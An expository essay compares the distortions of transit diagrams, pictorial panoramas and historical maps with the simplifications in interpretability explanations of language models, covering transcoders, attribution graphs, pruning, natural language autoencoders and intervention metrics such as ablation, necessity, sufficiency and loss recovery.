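Experiments can isolate a map's effect on route choice because researchers can change the drawing without changing the railway. In an online experiment by Guo and colleagues, people who did not know Washington, DC, chose between a direct subway route and one with a change of trains. When the researchers increased the direct route's relative length on the map by 20%, up to 6% more participants chose the other route. With a 40% increase, up to 10% more did.

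In *East or West?*, Morgagni and Grison, researchers at the French national railway company, SNCF, then tried this with the Paris regional map. Between Juvisy and Corbeil-Essonnes, south of the city, passengers can take an eastern branch with three stops or a western branch with four. On the standard map, the eastern branch is 90 millimetres long and the western one 145. The researchers tested whether making the western branch look even longer would move more passengers to the eastern one. They had 256 regular users of the network stand in front of full-size printed maps and draw their routes with a felt pen.

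With the standard map, 66.0% of the answers used the eastern branch. The share was 70.8% when the western branch was relatively 20% longer, and 67.7% when it was 40% longer. The data are too thin to support Morgagni and Grison's view that this replicates the Washington result and also shows that people who know a network resist a large and obvious change. The participants were divided among eight versions of the map, so each percentage is based on about 96 answers, and the difference between 66.0% and 70.8% is about five answers. The overall test for differences between the maps fell just short of significance (p = 0.055), and the only significant differences between pairs of maps involved a version that also made the station at Juvisy look more complicated.

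Grison, Leprévost and Morgagni ran a much larger follow-up, *Do you believe in transit schematic maps?*, with 2,482 people recruited online who lived outside France and did not know the network.

| Version of the map | Regular users choosing east (Morgagni and Grison) | Newcomers choosing east (Grison and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 66.0% | 81.8% |
| Western branch relatively 20% longer | 70.8% | 84.1% |
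| Western branch relatively 40% longer | 67.7% | 87.5% |

The two columns are not directly comparable, because the first counts errors as a separate category and the second leaves them out. Among newcomers, the 40% change had a clear effect (p < 0.001), while any effect of the 20% change could have been due to chance (p = 0.17).

Redrawing a station had a far larger effect. On the standard map, 78.9% of newcomers who had to change trains did so at Juvisy. When Grison and colleagues drew another line between the two branches there, the share fell to 36.4%, and most people changed at the next station instead. But about a third of all answers in the experiment contained errors, often because people did not indicate a change of trains. The error rate was higher on the maps with redrawn stations, so some participants may have misunderstood the symbol without judging the change to be harder.

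None of these participants had to make the trip, and the eastern branch was already a sensible choice. So the experiments show that a drawing can influence a choice, but not that it made anyone's journey worse. SNCF wanted to relieve crowded lines, and the same method would do that whether or not it suited the individual passenger.

### From diagrams to pictures

The size of the effects in London, Washington and Paris is no guide to the size of any effect a panorama might have, because transit diagrams are schematic, not pictorial, and their readers see less of what is mapped. A passenger in a tunnel cannot see how far away the next station is, whereas a hiker can look up from a panorama and notice that the ridge is farther away than it seemed in the picture.

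The habit behind those effects is more likely to carry over. Many people read distances and directions from a drawing even when its designer did not intend it. *A Survey on Transit Map Layout* describes an experiment in which people received a schematic railway map of an unfamiliar city and an accurate street map that stopped short of one station. When asked where the missing station was, many copied its exact position relative to the other stations on the schematic, but individuals differed considerably.

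A picture could weaken this habit or strengthen it. Berann's enormous lodge is obviously exaggerated, but the distortion in a naturally painted valley is harder to notice. Suppose a valley trail and a ridge trail are both 3 kilometres long, and the artist has painted the valley three times as wide as it is. A hiker who has just crossed the valley and judges the ridge trail by it will expect to walk 1 kilometre. The Underground passenger makes the same mistake, but the consequences are worse for the hiker if it is late in the day.

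In each of these cases, the distortion does harm when readers draw conclusions from the quantity that the mapmaker distorted. LineDrive changes the lengths of roads, which doesn't matter to a driver who only looks for the next turn. The Underground map also changes lengths, which doesn't affect a passenger who counts stops, but a passenger who compares the lengths of two routes may choose the slower one. Keeping things in the right order doesn't prevent this mistake, since the Underground map shows the stations on each line in order and can still make the longer of two routes look shorter.

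Distorting a quantity does not always cause mistakes about it. The scale of the perspective map at Zion shrank towards the back, but hikers who had seen it did slightly better on questions about distance than those who had seen the conventional map. People may correct for this distortion without effort because they see distant things look smaller every day, but they have no such practice with a mountain range that a mapmaker has turned by 55 degrees.

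There appear to be no direct tests of that kind of distortion. Researchers could give one group of hikers a panorama of a park with the valley widened and the peaks turned, give a second group a panorama without those changes, and ask both to identify the peaks and estimate walking times. If Berann was right, the first group would recognise more peaks. It would also make larger errors about walks that cross the altered ground if the findings of the transit studies apply to panoramas. Without such a test, cartographers' judgment is the main evidence that his changes make the mountains easier to recognise and do little harm.

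## How are explanations of network internals simplified?

Berann already knew what a mountain was when he enlarged one, but researchers who explain a neural network first have to decide what counts as a landmark in it. That decision already simplifies the network, and the later steps simplify it further, as one published explanation shows.

Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model made by Anthropic, continues with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues explain this answer with a diagram of a few labelled boxes. One chain of arrows runs from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "say Austin", and another runs from "capital" to "say Austin". Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) described the method used to make the diagram in *Circuit Tracing* and applied it to Haiku and to a smaller research model with 18 layers. They took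 some of their measurements only on the smaller model.

### A dictionary of features

The first step replaces neurons with features. An older tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and approximates each list of activations as a weighted sum of a few of those directions. Suppose the activations are (3, 4, 0.1) and the dictionary contains the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). Five times that direction is (3, 4, 0), so a single feature with an activation of 5 can replace all three numbers, but the 0.1 is lost.

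A sparse autoencoder describes a state of the network but not the step that led to it. A transcoder describes the step. It takes the numbers that enter a layer's neurons and uses a few features to predict what those neurons will produce. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and of every later one. The prediction for layer $\ell$ is

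$$\hat{y}_{\ell} = \sum_{k \le \ell} \sum_i a_{k,i}\, d_{k,i}^{\,\ell}$$

where $a_{k,i}$ is the activation of feature $i$ at layer $k$, and $d_{k,i}^{\,\ell}$ is the list of numbers that the feature adds at layer $\ell$ for each unit of activation. Training adjusts the transcoder to make the following total as small as possible:

$$\sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat{y}_{\ell} - y_{\ell} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{k,i} \tanh\left(c\, \lVert d_{k,i} \rVert\, a_{k,i}\right)$$

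The first part is the squared error, measured against the neurons' real output $y_{\ell}$. The second part is the sparsity penalty. Because tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, the penalty roughly counts the active features, and $\lambda$ sets how much each one adds to it. In the example with three numbers, a second feature could recover the missing 0.1, but this would lower the squared error by only 0.01. If another active feature adds more than 0.01 to the penalty, training leaves it out.

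This makes the result far more legible. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, but only about 235 are active on an average token. Its normalised reconstruction error is 21.7%, so the features fail to reproduce roughly a fifth of the variation in the neurons' output. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, with about 88 active at a time, and an error of about 11.5%. Part of the loss comes from concepts that no feature represents.

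A map's legend also restricts what can appear. If it has symbols for churches, woods and roads, the cartographer must draw everything else as one of these or omit it. But cartographers write their own legends and can decide what counts as a church. Training produces a transcoder's dictionary, and neither part of the formula rewards entries that make sense to people. The entries can also vary from one training run to the next. Barez and colleagues report that two sparse autoencoders trained from different random starting points often share fewer than half of their features.

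Letting features reach across layers also removes repeated steps from an explanation. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a version with a separate transcoder for each layer shows a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version collapses them into features at the first layer. The graph becomes easier to read, but it no longer shows a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthen each other. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original network contains this loop, the cross-layer version misrepresents how the network works. Cartographers make a similar trade when they draw a winding road as a straight line, but they know the road's actual shape.

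### A stand-in for the network

The researchers then run the network with the transcoder's predictions in place of its neurons' output. Errors build up in this replacement model because each layer works on the slightly wrong results of the layers before it. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues don't give this figure for Haiku, whose transcoder has almost twice the reconstruction error.

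The 50% agreement is hard to interpret. The test used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. This excluded easy tokens, so agreement on ordinary text may well be higher. But Barez and colleagues point out that the prompts were short and resembled the transcoder's training data, and that nobody has adequately tested such models on unusual input. Matching the top token is also a narrow test, since two models can agree on it for different reasons.

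Mapmaking has no equivalent of the replacement model. Berann painted the Tetons from maps and photographs of the mountains themselves. To do something comparable, he would have had to paint someone else's plaster copy of the range and present the picture as a view of Wyoming. The picture might still be good, but its quality would depend on the quality of the copy.

To get closer to the original network, the researchers build a separate version of the replacement model for each prompt. They add an error term at each layer and token, equal to the difference between the real output and the predicted one. They also freeze some scaling factors and the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier token, at their values in the original network. The output then matches the original exactly.

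The match is exact only because the error terms are defined as whatever was missing. They are correct for one prompt and may be wrong if a single word changes. Ameisen and colleagues say that the match does not guarantee that the two models use the same mechanisms, so they also run interventions on the original network.

Freezing attention simplifies the arithmetic, because one feature's influence on another can then be calculated by multiplying and adding. But it also leaves out why the model drew on one word and not another, which readers may want to know. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt". Haiku continues with "Sally", most likely using the two-step copying circuit described earlier for "Ada Lovelace". The graph shows only that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", not how the model found it. Older methods could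 show how, and Ameisen and colleagues admit that this case might count as a regression.

The gap is worse for a multiple-choice question. Asked when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, the model answers "B". The graph attributes this answer to a feature that is active on the text following "(B)", but it doesn't show how the model picked out 1945 as the right date. Ameisen and colleagues say that in many such cases the graphs are "essentially useless".

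A comparable map would show which roads carried traffic one morning but not the signals and diversions that sent it there. This omission is not a form of generalisation, because the routes between words in a language model change with every prompt, while a town's streets connect the same way for every traveller.

### Drawing the graph

The attribution graph for a prompt has a node for each active feature, each token in the prompt, each error term and each likely output. The strength of the arrow from one feature to another is the first feature's activation multiplied by the weight between them. The strengths of all the arrows into a feature add up to its total input.

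Error terms have arrows leading out but none leading in, so they "pop out of nowhere", as Ameisen and colleagues put it. They resemble the blank areas that mapmakers used to leave where nobody had surveyed the land, because a reader can see from them where the explanation stops. In one example, Haiku refused a request for malicious software that a user had disguised with scrambled capitals and spelling. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace what had set off the refusal.

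Ameisen and colleagues measure such gaps with two scores. The completeness score is the share of the input to important nodes that comes from features and words rather than errors. The replacement score is stricter because it counts only influence that can be traced from the output back to the prompt. If each of two successive steps gets 80% of its input from known sources, only 64% of the influence can be traced across both. On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", the cross-layer design had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37. These figures come from one example, but they show why Ameisen and colleagues prefer the cross-layer design despite what it hides.

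The graph also omits every inactive feature, although a feature's inactivity can be the reason for an answer. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which are active by default. They stay active when a prompt mentions Michael Batkin, an invented person, but features for familiar people suppress them when it mentions Michael Jordan, so the model answers. The graph for the Jordan prompt leaves out the suppressed features unless researchers already suspect that these features matter and add them by hand. Similarly, a map may show a dry valley and a dam above it, but not the river that would run there without the dam.

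### Cutting it down

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows, so a program prunes it. The program first calculates each node's influence on the output along every possible path, multiplying the shares at each step. If "Texas" features supply 60% of the input to "say Austin", and "Dallas" supplies half of the input to "Texas", then the influence of "Dallas" on "say Austin" by this route is 30%. The program then keeps the most influential nodes until they account for about 80% of the total influence, and prunes the remaining arrows by a similar rule. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one arrow in 500.

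Ameisen and colleagues call their cut-off points arbitrary and say that they chose them by hand, to keep the important paths while making the graph small enough to read. They show what different choices do to a prompt that asks for an acronym:

| Share of influence to keep | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (the usual setting) | 55 | 0.70 |
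| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 55 makes it much easier to read but lowers the score by 0.17. Readers of the smaller graph cannot tell that anything was removed.

Suppose five contributions of 5, 3, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 feed an output, for a total of 10. Keeping only the two largest retains 8, or 80%. The drawing then looks complete, since it is identical to one of an output with only two causes. A reader who compares the two arrows will conclude that the first supplied 62.5% of the input, when it supplied half. If the output needs an input of at least 9 to become active, the two contributions shown could not have activated it on their own.

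Pruning most resembles removing buildings from a map, but removing buildings does less damage. A visitor can follow a tourist map to the cathedral even if it leaves out every ordinary house, because the route doesn't depend on the houses. In a network the contributions add up, so the ones that the program deletes produced part of the output.

### Boxes, names and the published picture

A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. To reduce it further, researchers combine features with similar roles into groups called supernodes. In another acronym prompt, three features respond to "digital" in different letter cases and contexts, but only the word's first letter matters for the acronym, so one box can represent all three. Cartographers similarly draw a cluster of houses as a single built-up area.

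A cartographer can group houses by a rule about how close together they must be. Ameisen and colleagues tried to group features automatically but found no method that covered all the groupings they needed. Instead, they group features by hand, according to the point they want to make about the mechanism, and concede that this probably loses information. They group features partly because individual features are often too specific. The researchers collected twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, so any box labelled "say 'during'" has to combine features that each cover only some of the cases.

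The boxes also need names, and Lindsey and colleagues describe their short labels as "very rough interpretations". One feature in the "Texas" group is active on text about law and government in Texas. A feature that Ameisen and colleagues place in a "Michael Jordan" group is more active on the word "synergy" than on the basketball player.

A feature's label can mislead both when the feature is active and when it is inactive. Suppose a feature called "Texas" is active on 100 tokens in a sample of text, of which 70 are about Texas and 30 are about the laws of other states. Anyone who assumes that the tokens it is active on are about Texas will be wrong 30% of the time. If the sample contains 700 tokens about Texas, the feature is also inactive on 90% of them, so its inactivity is almost no evidence that a token isn't about Texas.

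The second kind of error can arise from the sparsity penalty. When a specific feature already covers part of a general one, training can reduce the number of active features by leaving the general one off. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for words starting with S that is inactive on "short" because "short" has its own feature. "Starts with S" is then a reasonable name for the general feature, but the feature is unpredictably inactive on some words that start with S.

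To name a feature, researchers usually read texts that activate it, starting with the strongest activations. The weak activations, which come later, are often the ones that mix unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues could check their labels for arithmetic features against every two-digit addition problem, and they found numerous mistakes. For example, they had labeled one feature as responding to sums ending in 5, when it responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They wonder how much worse their labels must be for dozens of similar features involved in refusing requests, which nobody can check this way.

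Short labels can be defended because only one side of a feature may matter on a given prompt. The legal side of the Texas feature has little to do with naming the state's capital, so "Texas" is a fair name in that diagram. The label becomes a problem when a reader applies it to another prompt, because readers take a feature's label as a description of what it does. Place names rarely cause this problem, since a name like Newport only has to identify the town and readers don't expect the town to be new.

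Changes to a graph's layout are less serious. Ameisen and colleagues arrange nodes vertically by their layer in the network. Lindsey and colleagues instead place each node according to the longest path from the prompt to it, so that arrows always point upwards. They also merge the error terms of all layers into one node for each token. Moving the nodes resembles displacement on a map. The graph no longer shows each node's layer, but it keeps the order of the steps.

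The diagram that most readers see is simpler still. Lindsey and colleagues say that for clarity they often present "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications" of what their methods uncovered. For example, they leave out what they call "boring" circuits, such as features that indicate that an addition prompt is about numbers, though they say these features are essential to how the model works. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour the final diagrams account for, because the diagrams intentionally omit necessary parts. The completeness and replacement scores therefore apply to the fuller graph, which few readers will open even though both teams publish interactive versions.

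Lindsey and colleagues also select which prompts to present. They estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published successes. The estimate is informal, and they don't state a test for what counts as satisfying. They add that even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The closest equivalent in cartography is an atlas that covers only the towns that were easy to survey. Readers of that atlas could look up a town and find it missing, but readers of a set of case studies have no list of the prompts that failed.

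### Descriptions in sentences

Reading an attribution graph takes training and, by Lindsey and colleagues' estimate, an hour or two. Anthropic writes in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), its announcement of a newer method, that tools such as sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs "don't speak for themselves". The new method describes activations in ordinary English.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model they want to explain. The first, the verbaliser, receives the list of activations at one layer and one token, and writes a few short passages about it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only those passages and tries to reproduce the original list. Training rewards both for getting the list right. The researchers measure success as the fraction of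 variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared error of the reconstruction}}{\text{average squared error of always guessing the mean}}$$

Their systems for three Claude models reach 0.6 to 0.8, so the text preserves a good deal of the information. (This does not make them worse or better than a transcoder with an error of 21.7%, which reconstructs something else.)

The formula does not require the text to be readable. In some early runs, the descriptions became garbled while the reconstruction kept improving. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both copies on summaries by another Claude model, which they ask to imagine what a language model would be "thinking" as it reads a passage. They also penalise the verbaliser for drifting too far from the style of those summaries. The descriptions are therefore legible partly because their style comes from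 another model's guesses at what they should sound like, and the researchers accept that this introduces unknown biases.

Many details in the verbaliser's descriptions are false. For a text about Korean historical records, the description named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Broad claims about a text's subject are right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recur at several tokens are more reliable than those that appear once. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for their themes. But they could check only claims about the text. It is an assumption that this way of reading also works for claims about the model's internal reasoning, which cannot be checked against anything.

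The descriptions also leave out most of what an attribution graph is meant to show. They report what one list of numbers seems to contain, but not how the model computed it or what later layers do with it. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that the choice of layer can affect what a description reveals. They used versions of an open model that researchers had trained to keep a secret word. For six of the words, a verbaliser trained on layer 24 revealed the secret more reliably when they gave it activations from an earlier layer. Giving it many layers at once also helped, but it still described a single moment and did not show how one part of the computation influenced another.

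Explanations can also leave things out when researchers combine activations by arithmetic, as in "king" minus "man" plus "woman", which should give a result close to "queen". *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that descriptions of such combinations mostly name the target and rarely mention the subtracted word. Attribution graphs have a similar gap, since they miss suppressed features.

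It is also hard to tell whether a plausible detail in an explanation came from the activations or was the verbaliser's guess. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) raises the problem that a verbaliser starts as a copy of the model it describes, and so tends to make the same predictions. Activation oracles, a related method, answer a researcher's questions about an activation, and the question gives them another cue for guessing. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some, rewording a question changed the scores by up to 10%.

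In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) object to the new method on the grounds that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation while being wrong about what that activation does. A high reconstruction score does not rule out this error. Cartography has no operation that turns a map into prose, but guidebooks do a similar job, and a similar test of them would have the same flaw. Suppose a geographer had to redraw each town from its guidebook entry alone. An entry that reads "the city whose tower leans because the architect designed it that way" would pass, because the geographer would recognise Pisa and draw it from memory, even though the explanation of the tower is false.

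Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have evidence against the most extreme version of this worry, that the descriptions carry a hidden code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts or translating them into French barely reduces the score, so the reconstructor relies on their meaning. Deleting true claims hurts the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. But false claims that are related to the text still help the reconstruction, as the entry on Pisa would, and the differences in score are too noisy to tell whether an individual claim is true.

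A higher score does not necessarily make the descriptions more useful either. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether descriptions revealed when a book was written, or which technique a model used to solve a mathematics problem. Results on both tests improved early in training and then declined, even though reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the descriptions lost information that helped little in reconstructing the activation and gained information that helped more, regardless of its value to a human reader.

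They also tried to reduce the false claims directly, using another model to reward true statements and penalise false ones. Doing this throughout training made the descriptions vague and full of hedges, since a vague statement is less likely to be false. They now apply the reward only for a short period at the end of training, which makes the checkable claims substantially more accurate without making the descriptions much worse in other ways.

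## How can the distortion in a map or an explanation be measured?

Cartographers measure the distortion of a map by comparing it with an accurate modern one. They look for control points, places they can identify on both maps, such as bridges and street corners. *Mapmaking Process Reading from Local Distortions in Historical Maps* (2024), a study of a Japanese castle map, recommends using many points of various kinds, spread evenly over the sheet, and avoiding anything that may have moved. Floods, earthquakes and a railway had changed the streets on the outskirts of Takada, the town on that map, so the study has no control points there and can't measure how distorted that part of the map is.

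### Fitting one map to another

An old map may have north at an angle or use an unfamiliar scale, and neither is a distortion. The first step is therefore to find the shift, rotation and single scale that bring the two sets of points as close together as possible:

$$X = p + ax - by, \qquad Y = q + bx + ay$$

Here $(x, y)$ is a control point's true position, and $(X, Y)$ is where a map with one consistent scale would put it. The numbers $p$ and $q$ shift the whole map, $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$ is the scale, and $\arctan(b/a)$ is the angle of rotation. Least squares gives the values of $a$, $b$, $p$ and $q$ that minimize the sum of squared distances between each $(X, Y)$ and the point's position on the old map. The remaining differences are called residuals.

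Two control points always fit exactly, however bad the map is, so only additional points can show distortion. The geographer Waldo Tobler introduced this way of comparing maps in 1965 and called it bidimensional regression, according to *BiDimRegression* (Carbon, 2013).

The free program MapAnalyst does the calculation and draws the residuals on the map, either as lines from each place to where it should be or as a grid that bends with the distortion. Jenny, Weber and Hurni (2007), in *Visualizing the Planimetric Accuracy of Historical Maps with MapAnalyst*, applied it to a 1798 map of the area around Basel, using 343 pairs of points. The scale was about 1:175,000 in the west and about 1:190,000 in the east. They concluded that the mapmaker had probably combined at least two older maps.

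Residuals can also show that one map is a copy of another. Jenny and Hurni (2011), in *Studying cartographic heritage*, compared a Swiss manuscript map from around 1798 with two possible sources. The manuscript's errors matched those of one source almost exactly and were unlike those of the other. Two good surveys of the same area should agree even if neither was copied from the other, so shared errors are much better evidence of copying than shared accuracy.

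### What a single fit can hide

Suppose that four landmarks stand along a straight road, at 0, 1, 2 and 10 kilometres, and a pictorial map shows them at 0, 3, 6 and 10 centimetres. The order is right, but a reader who assumes that a centimetre stands for a kilometre will take the first kilometre for three and the last eight for four. The best single scale for this map is 0.85 centimetres per kilometre, which gives these residuals:

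| True position | Position on the map | Position at the best single scale | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 km | 0 cm | 2.0 cm | −2.0 cm |
| 1 km | 3 cm | 2.8 cm | +0.2 cm |
| 2 km | 6 cm | 3.7 cm | +2.3 cm |
| 10 km | 10 cm | 10.5 cm | −0.5 cm |

A common summary of such residuals is the root mean squared error, which *Georeferencing and Georectification* (Lippitt, 2020) recommends. It is the square root of the average squared residual. Here it is 1.5 centimetres, or about 1.8 kilometres on the ground. Another summary is $R^2$, the share of the variation in the map positions that the fit accounts for. In this example it is 0.83, which is fairly high even though the map's scale is six times larger at one end than at the other.

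The individual residuals can mislead too. The landmark at 1 kilometre seems almost perfectly placed, but the road on both sides of it is about three and a half times too long for the fitted scale. The Takada study criticises residuals because they show only what is left after the fit removes the distortion of the map as a whole.

Real maps have the same problem. Carbon compared the positions of 13 landmarks on the official Paris metro map, a schematic diagram, with their positions on an accurate map. The $R^2$ was 0.938, the lowest among the maps he tested, compared with 0.996 for a 1789 map of the city. A reader who saw only the 0.938 would be unlikely to guess that the metro map's designers had distorted it on purpose.

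Control points also show error only at the places someone has marked. If Berann painted the Old Faithful Lodge 1.2 kilometres long but centred it correctly, a control point at its centre would show no error. Detecting the enlargement would take points at both ends of the building.

### Measuring each part of the map

When a map's scale varies, it is better to fit each part separately. The Takada study did this for a map that the town's lord had to submit under a 1644 order from the shogun, Japan's military ruler. It made a separate fit around each of 115 control points, based mainly on the closest neighbouring points. Each fit also allowed the east-west scale to differ from the north-south scale.

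From east to west, the Takada map enlarges part of the merchants' and artisans' quarter by a factor of 1.5 and the inner castle by only about 1.2. Historians already knew that such maps enlarge the castle, and some thought that this reflected the high rank of the samurai. These measurements count against that explanation, at least for this map. The distortion is also unlikely to be a surveying error, because the street lengths written on the map are generally accurate.

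According to the study, the painters distorted the map because they wanted a balanced picture with the castle's main gate in the middle. Its figures only weakly support this. The distances from the gate to the western and eastern edges of the town have a ratio of 1.0 to 0.9 on the castle map and 1.0 to 1.1 on a modern one, so the gate would have been about as close to the middle without any distortion. The measurements show what the painters enlarged, but their reasons are still a matter of interpretation.

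Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Art and Functionality*, measured a true pictorial map, a 1936 view of the Japanese city of Akita by Hatsusaburo Yoshida. They joined 361 control points into 712 triangles and worked out how each triangle had changed between the ground and the picture. Two of their measures use the largest and smallest amounts of stretching in a triangle, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$:

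$$\text{average scale} = \frac{\sigma_1 + \sigma_2}{2}, \qquad \text{unevenness} = \frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_2}$$

If the artist enlarged a patch threefold in one direction and left it alone in the other, the patch has an average scale of 2 and an unevenness of 3. In the centre of Akita, the unevenness was typically between 2 and 5. Towards the edges of the picture, where the land was strongly compressed, it was often higher and sometimes above 20. Wu and colleagues see this as Yoshida's deliberate method of enlarging the subject and squeezing a wide region in around it. Some of the unevenness must come from the oblique viewpoint, though, and these measures do not separate that from the artist's own changes.

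Some triangles near the edges were reversed, so three places in clockwise order on the ground appear in anticlockwise order in the picture. A traveller going from the first place to the second would expect the third on the left and find it on the right. Stretching alone can't cause this, so it is a more serious failure than a wrong distance. None of the measures Wu and colleagues calculated detects these reversals, a limitation they acknowledge.

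### Removing a part of the network

Researchers test an explanation of a network by changing the network and checking whether its output changes as the explanation predicts, because they have no equivalent of an accurate modern map to compare the explanation with. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, distinguish such interventions from purely observational methods. Observation can show that an activation contains information about Texas, for instance, but not that the model uses this information to answer.

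The simplest intervention is ablation, which removes a part's contribution. Researchers replace its activations with zero, with their average, or with values from a different prompt. If $M$ is a score for the behaviour, such as the probability of the right answer, the effect of part $S$ on a prompt is

$$\text{effect of } S = M_{\text{original}} - M_{\text{without } S}$$

Barez and colleagues define two further scores, using averages over many prompts:

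$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{M_{\text{without } S}}{M_{\text{original}}}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{M_{\text{only } S}}{M_{\text{original}}}$$

To measure the sufficiency of a circuit $S$, researchers keep $S$ and replace the activations of everything else in the model. Suppose the full model gives the right answer with an average probability of 0.80. If this falls to 0.20 without the circuit, the circuit's necessity is (0.80 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 0.75. If the circuit alone achieves 0.60, its sufficiency is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75.

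A part's necessity and sufficiency scores can differ completely. If either of two parts can produce the answer without the other, ablating one changes nothing, so each has a necessity of 0 and a sufficiency of 1. A researcher who tested only necessity would call both parts irrelevant. If the answer requires both parts, each has a necessity of 1 and a sufficiency of 0. Barez and colleagues say that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically explains 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour.

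A high necessity score can also be uninformative, since removing a whole early layer would ruin almost any answer. Specificity is meant to detect this. It is the size of the effect on the behaviour in question divided by the summed sizes of the effects on that behaviour and a set of others, ignoring their signs. If an ablation lowers the target score by 0.6 and two unrelated scores by 0.1 and 0.5, its specificity is 0.6 / 1.2 = 0.5. Barez and colleagues also recommend ablating randomly chosen parts of the same total size for comparison.

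### Checking the strength of the arrows

Ablating every connection in a large network separately takes a long time, so researchers often estimate the effects instead. One method, edge attribution patching, runs the network on two versions of a prompt and calculates how steeply the output responds to a small change in each connection. It then multiplies that slope by the difference between the two runs. This takes three passes through the network, regardless of the number of connections.

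The estimate fails when a small change and a large one have different effects. The neuron in the first section's example had inputs of 2 and 1, a sum of −2 and an activation of 0. Changing the second input slightly leaves the activation at 0, so the slope and the estimated effect of that input are both zero. But removing the input raises the activation to 1.

Barez and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the importance that a method assigns to a part with the measured effect of an intervention, over many prompts. The comparison can use correlation or average error, and the two can disagree, as order and distance can on a map. Suppose a method gives a part scores of 5, 4 and 3 on three prompts, and the measured effects are 5, 1 and 0.5. The scores put the prompts in the right order, so the rank correlation is 1. But the average error is about 1.8, and someone relying on the scores would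 think the part mattered almost as much on the second prompt as on the first.

### Swapping activations between prompts

Ablation shows that a part matters, but not what it does. An interchange intervention tests a claim about its content by copying activations from one prompt into another. Suppose an explanation of the Dallas example says that certain activations represent the state. A researcher could replace them with the corresponding activations from a prompt about San Francisco. If the explanation is right, the answer should change from "Austin" to "Sacramento". The score is the share of the difference between the two prompts that the swap reproduces:

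$$\text{recovery} = \frac{M_{\text{swapped}} - M_{\text{Dallas}}}{M_{\text{San Francisco}} - M_{\text{Dallas}}}$$

If the probability of "Sacramento" is 0.02 on the Dallas prompt, 0.82 on the San Francisco prompt and 0.62 after the swap, the recovery is (0.62 − 0.02) / (0.82 − 0.02) = 0.75. The score is hard to interpret when the two prompts give similar results, because the denominator is then close to zero. It can also be negative or exceed 1.

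In causal scrubbing, researchers instead make changes that should not matter according to the explanation, and check that the model's behaviour stays the same. Suppose an explanation says that one part of a model represents only the last digit of the first number in an addition. On the prompt "36 + 59", a researcher can replace that part's activations with those from "76 + 59", since both first numbers end in 6. The explanation passes if the answer stays at 95. An answer of 135 would mean that the part also carried the tens digit, so the explanation was incomplete.

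The choice of replacement affects how strict the test is. A researcher who believes a part represents the state might replace its Dallas activations with Houston ones. The answer would still be "Austin" even if the part actually represented the city, because Houston is also in Texas. To expose the mistake, the researcher would need a question whose answer differs between the two cities.

### How a score of 0.9 can hide a failure

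Some explanations rest on an approximate copy of the activations, such as the output of a transcoder. Researchers can insert the copy into the network and measure how much worse its predictions become. Loss is a measure of prediction error, so lower is better, and loss recovery compares three versions of the network:

$$\text{loss recovery} = \frac{L_{\text{reconstructed}} - L_{\text{ablated}}}{L_{\text{original}} - L_{\text{ablated}}}$$

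Suppose the original network has a loss of 2.0, ablating the part raises it to 10.0, and inserting the approximate copy gives 2.8. The loss recovery is (2.8 − 10.0) / (2.0 − 10.0) = 0.9. (A milder ablation would give the same copy a lower score.)

The copy adds 0.8 to the average loss, but the score doesn't show how that increase is distributed across inputs. If the original loss is 2.0 and the ablated loss is 10.0 on every input, the copy could add 0.8 to each, or it could add nothing on nine tenths of the inputs and 8.0 on the remaining tenth. In the second case, the loss on that tenth would be 10.0, the same as if the part had been ablated, but the overall score would still be 0.9.

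The road map with an $R^2$ of 0.83 has the same problem. It is worse in a network if the bad tenth consists of unusual requests, because a safety researcher may most want to understand those.

The remedy that worked for the Takada map should help here too. Researchers could calculate loss recovery separately for different kinds of input and publish the worst results beside the average. They would have to choose the kinds of input, though, and a failure spread across all of them would stay hidden.

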